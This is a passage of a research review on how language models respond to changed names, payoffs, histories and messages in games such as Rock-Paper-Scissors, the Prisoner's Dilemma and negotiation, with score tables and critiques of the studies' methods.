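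This supports the paper's conclusion that changed payoffs exposed more failures than changed names. It is also consistent with *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025), which compared six models with human players in the same two games. The reasoning models did better than the general ones when the best move was analytically obvious, but they struggled to work out and adapt to an opponent's strategy.

The paper also measures "opponent comprehension", the first round after which a model does at least as well as its opponent in 90% of the remaining rounds. This measure can be misleading, because two models that cooperate from the start get the best possible result without understanding anything about each other. A player who always cooperates with the alternating program in the Stag Hunt fails the test, even though its score of 56 points is better than any of those five-game averages.

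### Rock-Paper-Scissors with the rules reversed

In Rock-Paper-Scissors, players gained 1 point for a win, lost 1 for a loss and scored 0 for a tie. Each game lasted 24 rounds. Georgousis and colleagues changed only the names by reversing the usual rules, and the prompt stated that Scissors beat Rock, Rock beat Paper and Paper beat Scissors. This game has the same payoff structure as the ordinary one, but its names conflict with a rule that appears very often in a model's training text. That makes it a harder test than using unfamiliar names.

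These are the average scores against the program that repeats a fixed cycle:

| Model | Direct prompt, usual rules | Direct prompt, reversed | Step by step, usual rules | Step by step, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.0 | −4.4 | 3.8 | −9.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13.6 | −12.4 | 19.6 | 18.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 19.6 | 2.2 | 21.0 | 8.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.2 | −2.6 | 19.6 | 15.8 |
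| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 19.2 | −7.2 | 19.8 | 12.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.8 | −7.4 | 12.4 | −4.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.8 | −7.4 | 19.0 | −8.2 |
| Mistral Large | 20.8 | −12.4 | −1.0 | −6.2 |

Choosing at random would earn about zero, so a clearly negative score suggests that a model is repeating the same mistake. It probably predicts the program's next move correctly but replies according to the usual rules. When the rules are reversed, a model that correctly expects Rock and plays Paper loses. In two games with majority voting, Mistral Large averaged −22.0, where the lowest possible score was −24.

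The scores alone don't prove this explanation, because a model that responds to the program's last move instead of its next one can also lose steadily to a program that cycles through its moves. That alternative is less plausible for Claude Sonnet 4, which easily beat the same kind of opponent under the usual rules. Asking for step-by-step reasoning restored most of the score for Claude 3.7 without thinking and for Claude 4, but it didn't bring Claude 3.5, DeepSeek, Llama or Mistral above zero.

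With the direct prompt, scores for seven of the eight model settings fell below zero when only the names changed. The paper's description of the stronger models as relatively stable under new names in this game too doesn't fit these scores.

### What tripling one result should change

In another version, the usual rules applied, but Paper won 3 points from Rock. Rock still won 1 point from Scissors, and Scissors still won 1 point from Paper.

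To find the equilibrium, suppose that the opponent plays Rock, Paper and Scissors with probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*. The expected payoffs are

- Rock: −3*p* + *s*
- Paper: 3*r* − *s*
- Scissors: *p* − *r*

At equilibrium, a player must be indifferent between the three actions, or they would drop the worse ones and become predictable. The game is symmetric and one player's gain is the other's loss, so each action must also be worth zero. Setting the three expressions to zero gives *s* = 3*p*, *s* = 3*r* and *r* = *p*. As the probabilities add up to 1, the solution is

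*r* = 1/5, *p* = 1/5, *s* = 3/5

A sound player therefore moves towards Scissors, the one action not involved in the tripled result. Scissors beats Paper, which may look attractive because it can win 3 points. Scissors also never risks more than 1 point, while Rock can lose 3.

Georgousis and colleagues correctly say that the equilibrium is no longer uniform, but they expect sensitive players to shift "toward the higher-reward actions". A scorer who took these to be Rock and Paper would misjudge a player at equilibrium, who plays each 20% of the time instead of 33%. The right mix also depends on the opponent. Against someone who chooses all three actions equally often, Paper is best, with an average gain of (3 + 0 − 1)/3 = 2/3 of a point per round.

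The paper reports that many models continued to choose the three actions about equally often under the new payoffs. By the same calculation, an opponent who noticed could play Paper every time and expect to win 16 points over 24 rounds.

The paper links this uniform play to total scores near zero, but such totals are weak evidence. Two copies of a model will average zero however badly they play, because one's gain is the other's loss. Any strategy also averages zero against an opponent playing the equilibrium strategy. High scores against the cycling program are no better as evidence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 13.6 to 35.0 when Rock against Paper counted triple, but the winning reply to each move stayed the same and just scored more. To measure sensitivity to payoffs, an evaluator needs to check how often the model chose each action against an opponent where the new payoffs change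 the model's best reply.

### Multiplying every payoff

Tripling one payoff changes the game, but multiplying every payoff by the same positive number doesn't. Whichever action was better is still better, just as a price comparison comes out the same in cents as in dollars. Rescaling every payoff is therefore a test of invariance, because a model's choices should stay the same even though the numbers change.

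Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested ten payoff scales, from 0.01 to 1,000, in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*. Five models each played a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma against copies of themselves. The game was presented as a police interrogation in which players chose "Option A" (defect) or "Option B" (cooperate) and tried to keep their total penalty low. The researchers ran 10,000 games in five languages and told each player to be either cooperative or selfish.

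All five models changed their behaviour with the scale. These are the lowest and highest cooperation rates across the ten scales:

| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% |

Chance alone would produce some difference between the highest and lowest rates, so the researchers shuffled the scale labels to see how large that difference would be. Every model's difference was larger than expected by chance.

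Across the five models combined, unconditional defection became less common as the penalties grew. Han and colleagues contrast this with a standard evolutionary model, in which players copy those who do better. Larger payoff differences make successful strategies spread more reliably, so unconditional defection takes over as the stakes rise. The evolutionary model produced this result under all 80 combinations of settings they tried.

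However, the combined trend comes mainly from GPT and Grok. Qwen became slightly less cooperative at larger scales, and Claude's rate dipped and then recovered. The evolutionary model also describes how strategies spread through a population, whereas each language model was a fixed player. A player who cares only about the penalties should not change its choices when the scale changes, so a shift towards defection would also have been a failure of invariance.

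The largest changes occurred among the smallest numbers, where penalties were fractions such as 0.02 and 0.06. The experiment can't show whether the models were reacting to small stakes or to decimal points.

At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when told to have a selfish personality than when told to have a cooperative one. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when given the cooperative personality, but Qwen still cooperated 68 percentage points more when told to be selfish.

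Han and colleagues don't claim to know why, but some models may misread penalties as winnings. Option B would then be dominant, since it brings 10 instead of 6 if the other player chooses A, and 2 instead of 0 if the other chooses B. A selfish model would therefore choose B, which the study counts as cooperation. The Arabic and Chinese prompts make this mistake easier, because they list penalties but state the goal as maximising a reward. The mistake wouldn't by itself explain why choices change with scale, since the wording stayed the same within each language. Still, "cooperation" in these results may not always reflect an intention to cooperate.

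### Making cooperation more costly

*Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, January 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with actions called only "L" and "R", and changed the payoffs in ways that should affect behaviour. The researchers asked each model 50 times what it would do in the first round and after each possible outcome of the previous round. The answers describe a strategy, which the researchers could compare with any opponent's.

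In one experiment, two players got 10 points each if both cooperated and *x* points each if both defected, with *x* ranging from 0 to 10. If only one defected, the defector got 10 + *x* and the cooperator got 0. Raising *x* increased the reward for defecting and reduced the advantage of mutual cooperation over mutual defection.

GPT-5 responded as theory suggests, moving from a forgiving strategy at low values of *x* to almost constant defection at high ones. Gemini and GPT-4o also became less forgiving. Llama cooperated unconditionally when *x* was 0 and less readily at higher values, though the decline was not steady.

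For every *x* below 10, Claude Sonnet 4 defected after the other player had exploited it and cooperated in all other cases. An opponent who always defects against this strategy gets 10 + *x* in one round and *x* in the next, for an average of 5 + *x*. An opponent who always cooperates gets 10 a round. The opponent therefore gets more by always defecting once *x* is above 5, but Claude did not change its strategy until *x* reached 10.

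Pal and colleagues also varied *w*, the probability that the game ends after each round, from 0.01 to 0.5. A player has less reason to protect a relationship that may end soon, so the researchers expected cooperation to fall as *w* rose. Gemini and GPT-5 became less cooperative, while Claude's and Llama's levels of cooperation did not change.

For Llama, ignoring the change was no mistake. Its strategy was to cooperate until someone defected and then to defect permanently. In this experiment, mutual cooperation paid 3, mutual defection paid 1 and a lone defector got 5. The game lasts 1/*w* rounds on average, so against Llama's strategy

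- cooperating throughout is worth 3/*w*
- defecting throughout is worth 5 + (1/*w* − 1) = 4 + 1/*w*

Cooperating is better whenever *w* is below 1/2, and the two actions are equally good at 1/2, so Llama's strategy was a Nash equilibrium against itself at every value tested. Gemini's and GPT-5's strategies were not equilibria at any of these values, although both models adjusted in the expected direction. An evaluator who counted only changes in behaviour would have ranked Gemini and GPT-5 above Llama, the reverse of their ranking by equilibrium play.

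In a final test, the models were told that each game would last exactly ten rounds. Defecting in the last round earns more whatever the other player does, because there is no later round in which to retaliate. Only GPT-5 defected in the last round. The other four models cooperated in every round against every opponent.

This may not be a failure to use decision-relevant evidence, because the models' goal is uncertain. The study's basic prompt defined the final reward as the total number of points but did not tell the model to maximise it. When Pal and colleagues added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points", Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o switched to defecting almost all the time. They may have cooperated before because they did not treat their own score as the only goal. Constant defection was not obviously a better strategy, since against a partner who retaliates it soon earns 1 point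 a round instead of 3.

### Choosing between equal options

Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, tested 59 versions of language models on choices where any answer was acceptable and the payoffs gave no reason to prefer one. Some prompts asked for a choice among arbitrary codes such as "ZK" and "RV" and explained that the codes had no meaning. Others used labels with an apparent order, such as "A1", or familiar words such as "risky".

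The models' choices were detectably uneven in 743 of 1,053 tests, each based on at least 40 usable answers. These were 199 of 363 tests with arbitrary codes, 245 of 309 with ordered labels and 299 of 381 with familiar words. One version of Cohere's Command chose "RV" in 47 of 48 answers, wherever it appeared in the list. Grok 3 chose the first option listed in all 50 of its answers.

The researchers had requested a temperature of zero, a setting that makes a model return its most probable answer instead of sampling from several. Under that setting, a very slight preference can determine almost every choice. Suppose a model picks option X over option Y whenever

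*u*(X) + *b* > *u*(Y)

where *u* is the payoff and *b* is a small bonus for X's label. If the payoffs are equal, X wins every time whether *b* is worth a thousandth of a point or a hundred points. The test can reveal which label the model prefers, but not how much it would give up for it. To measure that, an experimenter would have to raise the payoff of Y until the model switched.

Satla and Nagaraj gave the models a task in which each option had a score and the correct answer was the option with the highest score. The 24 versions with enough usable answers were right 93.18% of the time on average. An explicit difference in score evidently overrode most label preferences, though the result doesn't show how many of the errors were due to labels.

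Labels had a less visible effect on reasoning questions. GPT-4o answered 39 of 50 objective questions correctly both before and after Satla and Nagaraj changed the option labels, but 11 of its answers changed: five from right to wrong, five from wrong to right, and one from one wrong answer to another. Four answers also changed when they repeated the original prompt exactly, so the labels probably did not cause all 11 changes. Satla and Nagaraj chose this example after seeing the data to show that answers can change while the score stays the same, so it does not estimate how often this happens.

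Across all 60 questions, new labels changed more answers than an exact repeat of the question did. The difference was 6.7 answers per 100 in the original group of 18 model versions and 11.8 in a group of ten others, both run at a requested temperature of zero. It was 0.7 in 13 versions run without a temperature setting. These groups contain different models, so the results don't show that temperature caused the contrast.

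A preference between equal options can still lead to losses in a game, because in an equilibrium with random play the options are equal only while the opponent keeps to particular proportions. In the version of Rock-Paper-Scissors with the tripled result, all three actions are worth zero against an opponent who plays 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5. A model that always chooses Scissors loses nothing on average to that opponent. But an opponent who notices the habit can play Rock every time and win all 24 rounds. Gemma 4's habit of repeating one action in matching pennies, described earlier, exposes it to the same kind of loss.

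Experimenters can try to reduce the problem by choosing names for which a model has no strong preference. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) replaced the usual names in Rock-Paper-Scissors for this reason, and avoided the numbers 1, 2 and 3 because earlier work had found that models favour 1. In Satla and Nagaraj's results, more than half of the tests with arbitrary codes still produced uneven choices, which suggests that such codes are not a complete solution. Swapping the codes between actions across runs would at least keep a model's preferred code from always naming the same action.

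## What a player is called against what it has done

In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoffs determine the best move, but in most other games a player also has to predict what the other player will do. The other player's record is usually the best basis for that prediction. Names and descriptions may also help, or they may carry no information. When experimenters vary names and records separately, most language models respond to both.

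### Groups with arbitrary names

People tend to favour members of their own group even when the groups are arbitrary. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) tested fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models for the same tendency.

Each society had eight agents in two groups with names such as Blue and Gold. Chen reshuffled the names for every society, so they carried no information. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and saw a log of what it had given and received. The agent then made several more divisions, each in a fresh prompt. Chen varied whether it saw the log and whether it saw the two recipients' group names. Favouritism is the number of points given to the agent's own side minus the number given to the other side, and ranges from −10 to 10.

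In one version of the task, agents had to give away all ten points and received nothing themselves. In the other, they could keep as many as they liked. The table shows how much the group names alone added to favouritism, and how much the history of ten rounds added on top of that:

| Model | Names, must give | History, must give | Names, may keep | History, may keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
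| GPT-5.4 | 9.2 | 0.8 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 7.8 |
| o3 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 1.3 | 7.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

When agents had to give everything away, names alone produced between 6.2 and 9.6 points of favouritism in seven of the fifteen OpenAI models, and history often added very little. In six of those seven, the effects of names and history add up to almost exactly 10, the maximum, so history could not have added more. That limit doesn't explain why history added so little in GPT-4.1 mini, whose total was only 6.7.

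When an agent gives up nothing by choosing, its choice is a poor measure of how much a name matters, because even a slight preference can decide where every point goes, as with the arbitrary codes in the previous section. Once agents could keep points, the median effect of the names fell from about 6 to about 2 across the twelve models that had shown a sizeable effect. The effect of history rose to between 3.5 and 8 points in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models.

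Some of this reversal occurs because agents that keep more points have fewer to give away. Without a log, agents kept between 3.4 and 8.7 points on average, depending on the model. With a log, all but two models kept less than 3. Suppose an agent without a log keeps six points and gives the other four to its own group, for a favouritism score of 4. If a log makes it more generous and it gives its own group all ten, its score rises to 10, although its own group received everything it gave both times. The share of donated points that goes to each group would be a cleaner measure.

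Letting agents keep points also means that they lose points by giving, but not by favouring their own side. An agent that has decided to give away six points loses nothing more by giving them all to its own side. To measure how much a group name matters to a model, an experimenter could double every point given to the outsider, so that favouring the model's own side would reduce the total that recipients get.

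An agent that wants only points should keep all ten regardless of the names or the log, so neither is decision-relevant evidence for it. The log matters to an agent that also values something else, such as repaying generosity or fitting in. The experiment therefore shows what influences these models' choices but doesn't measure how well they play.

### Doing what the group has done

To find out what information agents used from the log, Chen replaced it with invented histories. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own side 9.0 points more than the other after a history in which each group favoured its own members. The difference was 0.2 after a history in which everyone split evenly, and −9.0 after one in which Terra's own group had favoured the other side. Extra generosity can't explain these results, because the preference changed sign. All 18 models moved in the same directions, though some moved much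 less.

Chen concludes that the agents conform to the behaviour they have observed. In live games, where agents generated their own history, GPT-6 Astra looked unbiased, splitting its points evenly in 590 of 592 replies. It had opened every live game with an even split, so its log contained only even splits to conform to. When given an invented history of groups favouring themselves, it favoured its own side by 5.6 points. Claude Opus 5.5 conformed selectively. It favoured the other side by 3.2 points when its own group had done so, but favoured its own side by only 0.8 points when its group had favoured itself.

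An agent still needs names to know which record applies to whom. When group names were hidden and recipients had new aliases, favouritism fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. The aliases made almost no difference in 11 of the 15 when group names were visible, and most models extended the favouritism to strangers who had just joined. Group names that meant nothing at the start had become a fairly good guide to how members behaved. In many societies this process began with the names, because agents with no other information favoured their own group in the early rounds, and the log then came to consist largely of that behaviour.

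Chen also tested how models respond when an individual's record differs from their group's. In one invented history, both groups generally favoured their own members, but one member of the agent's group had been stingy to the agent and one outsider had been generous. Eleven OpenAI models gave more to the generous outsider, but the four smallest OpenAI models gave more to the stingy insider, GPT-4.1 mini by 4.3 points. The prompt did not show the recipients' group names when the models chose. When Chen added them, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o shifted back towards their own group.

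A model that follows an individual's record in one test may follow the group name in another. GPT-5.6 Terra favoured the generous outsider by 8.9 points, but in a story where it had moved to a new group, it favoured that group over old companions who had been good to it. GPT-5.6 Luna and o3 kept rewarding their old companions.

The prompt's wording also matters, especially for smaller models. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose removed the history effect in GPT-4.1 mini, and Chen makes the strong claim about history only for the nine stronger models.

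### When a name is the right basis for a choice

In some games, players can tell their options apart only by name. Suppose two players win a prize if they write down the same letter of the alphabet. The prize is the same for every letter, so players who ignored the names could only choose at random, and would match once in 26 attempts on average. They do better by choosing a letter that stands out, called a focal point, so their choices should not be perfectly invariant to names.

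Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, gave 12 open questions of this sort to 16 models and 301 people in November 2025. The questions asked for a letter, a city, a colour and so on. Some players simply had to answer, some earned a reward for matching another player, and some earned it for giving a different answer. These are the percentages of pairs whose answers agreed:

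| Pair | No reward for either | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14 | 31 | 4 |
| Two copies of one model | 58 | 72 | 27 |
| Two models, all pairings | 36 | 52 | 8 |

The possible answers were the same in all three conditions, so the models were responding to the reward and not just repeating their favourite answers. They chose the number 1 in 5.8% of replies when asked for any positive number, and in 78.8% when they had to match someone else's answer. The letter E went from the fifth most common choice to half of all replies.

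The average hides models that responded badly to the rewards or not at all. Gemma 3 27B's choices matched 92% of the time with no reward, 92% when matching was rewarded and 93% when differing was rewarded. It was the best of the 16 models at matching, but its choices show no sign of being affected by the reward. Claude Sonnet 4's choices matched less often when matching was rewarded (79%) than when it wasn't (89%). Only the prompts with rewards included an instruction to think thoroughly, which may have contributed to these results. When Ballestero and colleagues added the instruction to the prompt without rewards, agreement fell from 57% to 45% among the 14 models still available, so the response to the matching reward was probably larger than the table suggests.

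People were much better at giving different answers. The models could list plenty of valid answers, and when the researchers told them to write out up to 100 and pick one at random, two copies agreed only 12% of the time. The models were evidently able to agree less than 27% of the time, but they didn't use this method when they were only offered a reward for differing.

### Reading an opponent's play

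Models can adapt to an opponent that has no informative name. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* reports repeated Prisoner's Dilemma experiments in which the opponent changed strategy partway through a game. The models adjusted within a few rounds, about as fast as people or faster. A fixed description of the opponent couldn't have caused that adjustment. But a player who copied the opponent's last move would adjust just as quickly, so the result doesn't show that the models had worked out the new strategy.

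Rock-Paper-Scissors is more demanding, because a player can win consistently only by predicting the opponent's next move. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026), four models played 300-round games against 15 programs that 411 people had also faced. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people did against programs with fixed patterns, mainly because they found the patterns sooner. The open model GPT OSS 120B got worse as the game went on, perhaps because it could not use a long history. Neither the models nor the people could exploit the most complex of the fixed patterns.

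Wang and colleagues then searched for short programs that could predict each player's next choice from the game so far. The simplest good program for the human players counted how often the opponent had chosen each move. The one for Gemini kept a larger table of how often each move had followed each previous move. Against an opponent who cycles through Rock, Paper and Scissors, the simple count can't predict the next move because each move appears a third of the time, but the table soon shows that Paper always follows Rock. The best program for GPT-5.1 used an even larger table. Wang and colleagues treat these programs as hypotheses, because a program can predict a model's choices without working the way the model does.

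Smaller models respond less consistently to another player's record. *SODE* (Jung, Oh et al., 2026) tested five open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters in a 30-round Prisoner's Dilemma against "generous" and "extortionate" programs. Qwen3 8B cooperated 53 percentage points more often with the generous programs than with the extortionate ones, and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 cooperated 33 points more often. Olmo 3 7B and Gemma 3 12B cooperated at nearly the same rate with both. Llama 3.1 8B cooperated slightly more with the extortionate programs.

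Jung and colleagues describe the weak response of Llama and Gemma as passive compliance that leaves them open to exploitation. But their prompt set the goal of maximising the total score, and by that standard retaliation was a poor choice. The harsher extortionate program cooperated with probability 0.692 after mutual cooperation and 0.538 after exploiting a cooperator, and it never cooperated after the model had defected. If the model always cooperates, the program's long-run rate of cooperation *x* satisfies

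*x* = 0.692*x* + 0.538(1 − *x*)

which gives *x* ≈ 0.64. Mutual cooperation paid 3 points and being exploited paid 0, so the model earns about 1.9 points a round. If it always defects, the program always defects too, and the model earns 1. Over 30 rounds, that is about 55 points against 30. A wide gap in cooperation between the two sorts of opponent shows that a model noticed the difference, but not that it used the information well.

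An older result shows more directly that a model can notice a pattern without using it. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 and other models of its generation on ten-round games. In one game, two players scored nothing unless they chose the same option. A match gave 10 points to the player who preferred that option and 7 to the other. GPT-4's opponent alternated between the two options, so GPT-4 could have averaged 8.5 points by matching it each round. Instead, GPT-4 always chose its own preferred option, which matched half the time and averaged 5 points.

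When the researchers asked GPT-4 to predict the other player's alternating moves, it did so correctly from the fifth round on. When they had it make that prediction before each choice, it began to alternate too.

### Editing the history

If a model follows the record of past play, changing that record should change its moves. *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper, tested this with GPT-4o mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played 20 rounds against a program that always defected. At round 14, the researchers left the record unchanged, deleted the opponent's defections from it, or cut it to the last three or seven rounds.

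Cooperation fell by 5.4 percentage points when the researchers changed nothing and by 5.1 when they deleted the defections. They conclude that the models had by then settled into retaliation that no longer depended on the evidence.

The experiment is too noisy to support that. In half the runs, the models never received a history, so there was nothing to edit. Cooperation still fell by 0.7 points in the untouched group and 5.9 points in the group with deleted defections, a difference that must be due to chance because the two groups had identical prompts. In the runs that did show the history, cooperation fell more in the untouched group (10.0 points) than in the group with deleted defections (4.2 points). A model that reads the record would behave this way, but the difference is only slightly larger than the one that chance produced in the runs without a history.

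The edits were also weak. Against a program that always defects, cutting the history to the last three rounds gave the models no reason to change their minds, because those rounds also contained only defections. In half the runs, the models wrote reflections after each round that stayed in the prompt, so a model could still read that its opponent had defected consistently after the defections themselves were deleted. Deleting the defections left cooperation 9.3 points lower in runs with reflections, but only 0.8 points lower in runs without them.

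The record had its clearest effect at the start of the game. Models that could see the history all cooperated in the first round, but after a single defection only about 4% cooperated in the next. Over the rounds before the edit, they cooperated 17% of the time, compared with 34% for models that saw no history. A better test would use a Stag Hunt, where editing the record could make cooperation the better choice instead of the worse one.

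### Descriptions of the players

A description of an opponent can change what its past moves imply about its future ones. In Akata and colleagues' version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated again with an opponent that defected once and then cooperated in every later round. It resumed cooperating when told that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. This is a sensible use of the description, because an accidental defection is weaker evidence of future defection than a deliberate one.

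The researchers also told GPT-4 that the opponent would defect once and cooperate in every other round. GPT-4 then defected in all ten rounds. Each player scored 8 points for mutual cooperation and 5 for mutual defection, while a lone defector scored 10, so constant defection scored 5 + 9 × 10 = 95 points. Constant cooperation would have scored 9 × 8 = 72. Both descriptions encouraged a kinder view of the opponent, but GPT-4 became more cooperative only after the description that left the opponent's future behaviour uncertain. A model responding only to the friendlier tone would have cooperated after both.

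Some descriptions of the other player affect models' choices much less than they should. In the coordination experiments, Ballestero and colleagues told models that the other player was either an identical copy or another person. The models' written reasoning changed accordingly, but their rates of agreement moved by only one or two percentage points. When players are rewarded for giving different answers, it matters that the other player is a copy, because any fixed rule for finding an unusual answer will lead both copies to the same one, and only choosing randomly helps. Yet agreement between copies fell by only 2 points. The "person" condition is harder to judge because the researchers compared each model's answers with other runs of the same model, not with people's answers.

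A label can also apply to the player. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, assigned demographic identities to some of the 22 models they tested on strategic games. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus reasoned better when given female identities, while Gemini 2.0 reasoned worse when given sexual-minority identities. A model might take such an identity as an instruction to imitate how that person would play, which could justify different goals but not worse reasoning about the same game.

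### A score that repeats the record

In another part of SODE, Jung and colleagues tested whether models respond to a player's rating. They had the same five small models play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with a stranger. The prompt gave the stranger's public score, from −5 to +5, along with a list of recent choices. Reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more often with high-scoring strangers than with low-scoring ones. For ordinary instruction-tuned models, the difference was 37 points.

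The experiment can't show whether the models used the score or the list of choices, because the score was the sum of the list, with +1 for each cooperative choice and −1 for each defection. In the sample prompt, a stranger with four cooperative choices and one defection has a score of +3.

The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is also a poor choice of game, because for a player who wants only points, the other player's good reputation strengthens the case for defecting. The models may have been following a social norm of being kind to those who are kind. When their choice was private, the reasoning models sometimes defected more against a stranger with a reputation score of +5 than against one with +4, which suggests that they occasionally put points first.

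A condition in which the score and the choices conflict would separate their effects. The game should be the Stag Hunt from the start of this report, where cooperating earns more points on average if the other player cooperates with probability above 1/3. The prompt would state that the score had been assigned at random, because otherwise it could be unclear which source to trust. The model's goal would be to earn as many points as possible.

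| Score shown | Recent choices | A model that follows the score | A model that follows the choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 4 of 5 cooperative | cooperates | cooperates |
| −3 | 1 of 5 cooperative | defects | defects |
| +3 | 1 of 5 cooperative | cooperates | defects |
| −3 | 4 of 5 cooperative | defects | cooperates |

SODE includes the combinations in the top two rows. The bottom two are new, and in those rows the choices determine the right answer. Chen's stingy insider and generous outsider are similar cases, in which a group name conflicts with an individual's record.

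An experimenter could also keep the score truthful and vary the record behind it. A score of +3 can come from three cooperative choices out of three or from nine out of fifteen. In a Stag Hunt where cooperating is worthwhile only if the other player's probability of cooperating is above 3/4, a player who takes the record as a fair guide should cooperate in the first case and defect in the second.

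### Messages from a partner

A partner's stated intentions may match or contradict its last action. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (September 2026), Lorè, Zhu and Heydari let players exchange one non-binding sentence before each round. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2) on ten-round versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Snowdrift, Stag Hunt and Harmony. The actions were called A and B, and A was the cooperative one.

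Players changed their action from one round to the next in 63.8% of cases without messages and 18.9% with messages. The high rate without messages came mostly from Qwen and Granite, which usually alternated between A and B for the whole game, even in Harmony, where A is dominant. In 591 of 600 Harmony games, both copies of Qwen switched in every round. The models might have been avoiding whichever action they had chosen last, a habit that would depend on the record of past rounds but use no strategic information from it.

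Messages also raised average payoffs by 0.4 to 1.0 points per player per round, depending on the game. To find out why messages mattered, Lorè and colleagues took decisions from completed games, changed only the latest message, and calculated the chance that the model's consecutive choices would differ. Compared with no message, the partner's real message lowered this chance by 12.9 percentage points for Qwen. Irrelevant text presented as the partner's message raised it by 8.2 points, so Qwen was not just responding to the presence of a message.

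The effect of a message on Qwen also depended on who had supposedly sent it. When the researchers attributed Qwen's own message to the partner, it lowered the chance by 13.1 points, about as much as the partner's real message did. The partner's message lowered it by only 4.4 points when they attributed it to Qwen. A player has good reason to make this distinction, because a partner's announcement can help predict the partner's next move. For the other three models, real messages had no comparable advantage over unrelated text or no message.

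The researchers also paired each possible last action by the partner with a standard message that stressed either mutual benefit or self-interest. After the partner chose A, the selfish message raised Gemma's expected rate of switching by 11.9 points relative to the cooperative message. After the partner chose B, it lowered the rate by 24.3 points. Gemma was therefore less likely to switch when the partner's message matched the partner's last action. Granite showed the same reversal, and the message's effect depended on the last action in all four models, though only slightly in Qwen.

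This is good evidence that the models combined what a partner said with what it had done. It doesn't show that they did so correctly, because a model can also become steadier by settling on the worse action.

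## Negotiators who know what the other side wants

A partner's past behavior and messages are indirect evidence of what it will do. In a negotiation, an experimenter can give the model more direct evidence by telling it what the other side cares about most.

Suppose a buyer and a seller have agreed on everything about a car except the warranty (0 to 4 years) and the delivery time (0 to 4 weeks). Each year of warranty is worth 2 points to the buyer and costs the seller 1. Each week of waiting is worth 2 points to the seller and costs the buyer 1. Measured from each side's worst outcome, three possible deals are worth:

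| Deal | Buyer | Seller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years, 2 weeks | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 4 years, 4 weeks | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 years, 4 weeks | 6 | 9 | 15 |

Two negotiators who know nothing about each other might meet halfway on both terms and get 6 points each. If they know each other's priorities, each can concede on the term that matters less to them, and both get 8. A seller who also knows that the buyer will accept anything worth at least 6 points can offer three years and four weeks and get 9.

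The list is decision-relevant evidence because it changes which offer is best. It also shouldn't hurt the negotiator who receives it. As long as the other side behaves as before, that negotiator can ignore the list and do as well as an uninformed one.

### A car sale with ten terms

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (May 2026), Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues tested whether language models get this benefit. Two copies of Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, negotiated a car sale covering price, delivery time, down payment, trade-in value, model, colour, interior, warranty, service and accessories. The researchers later repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1.

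Each side had a private utility, a weighted sum over the features of the contract:

*Uᵢ*(*x*) = Σ *θᵢₖ* *φₖ*(*x*)

Here *φₖ*(*x*) is the level of feature *k* in contract *x*, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *θᵢₖ* is the weight that side *i* puts on it. The weight is negative if the side wants less of the feature, as a buyer does with price. The researchers drew new weights for every trial and rescaled the results so that 0 was a side's walk-away point and 1 was its ideal contract.

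In the four conditions, the list of the other side's priorities went to nobody, the buyer, the seller or both. It sorted those priorities into critical, important and flexible, and came with advice to use them for the agent's own gain and never to concede anything for free. There were 100 trials per condition, with these results for Qwen3:

| Who had the list | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | Total | No deal |
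|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

Giving the list to the seller helped the buyer. The buyer gained 0.069, more than three times the standard error, while the seller lost 0.044, which is less than twice the standard error and could be chance. With DeepSeek-R1, the buyer gained 0.070 and the seller lost 0.016. Giving the list to the buyer made little difference to the buyer's result with either model.

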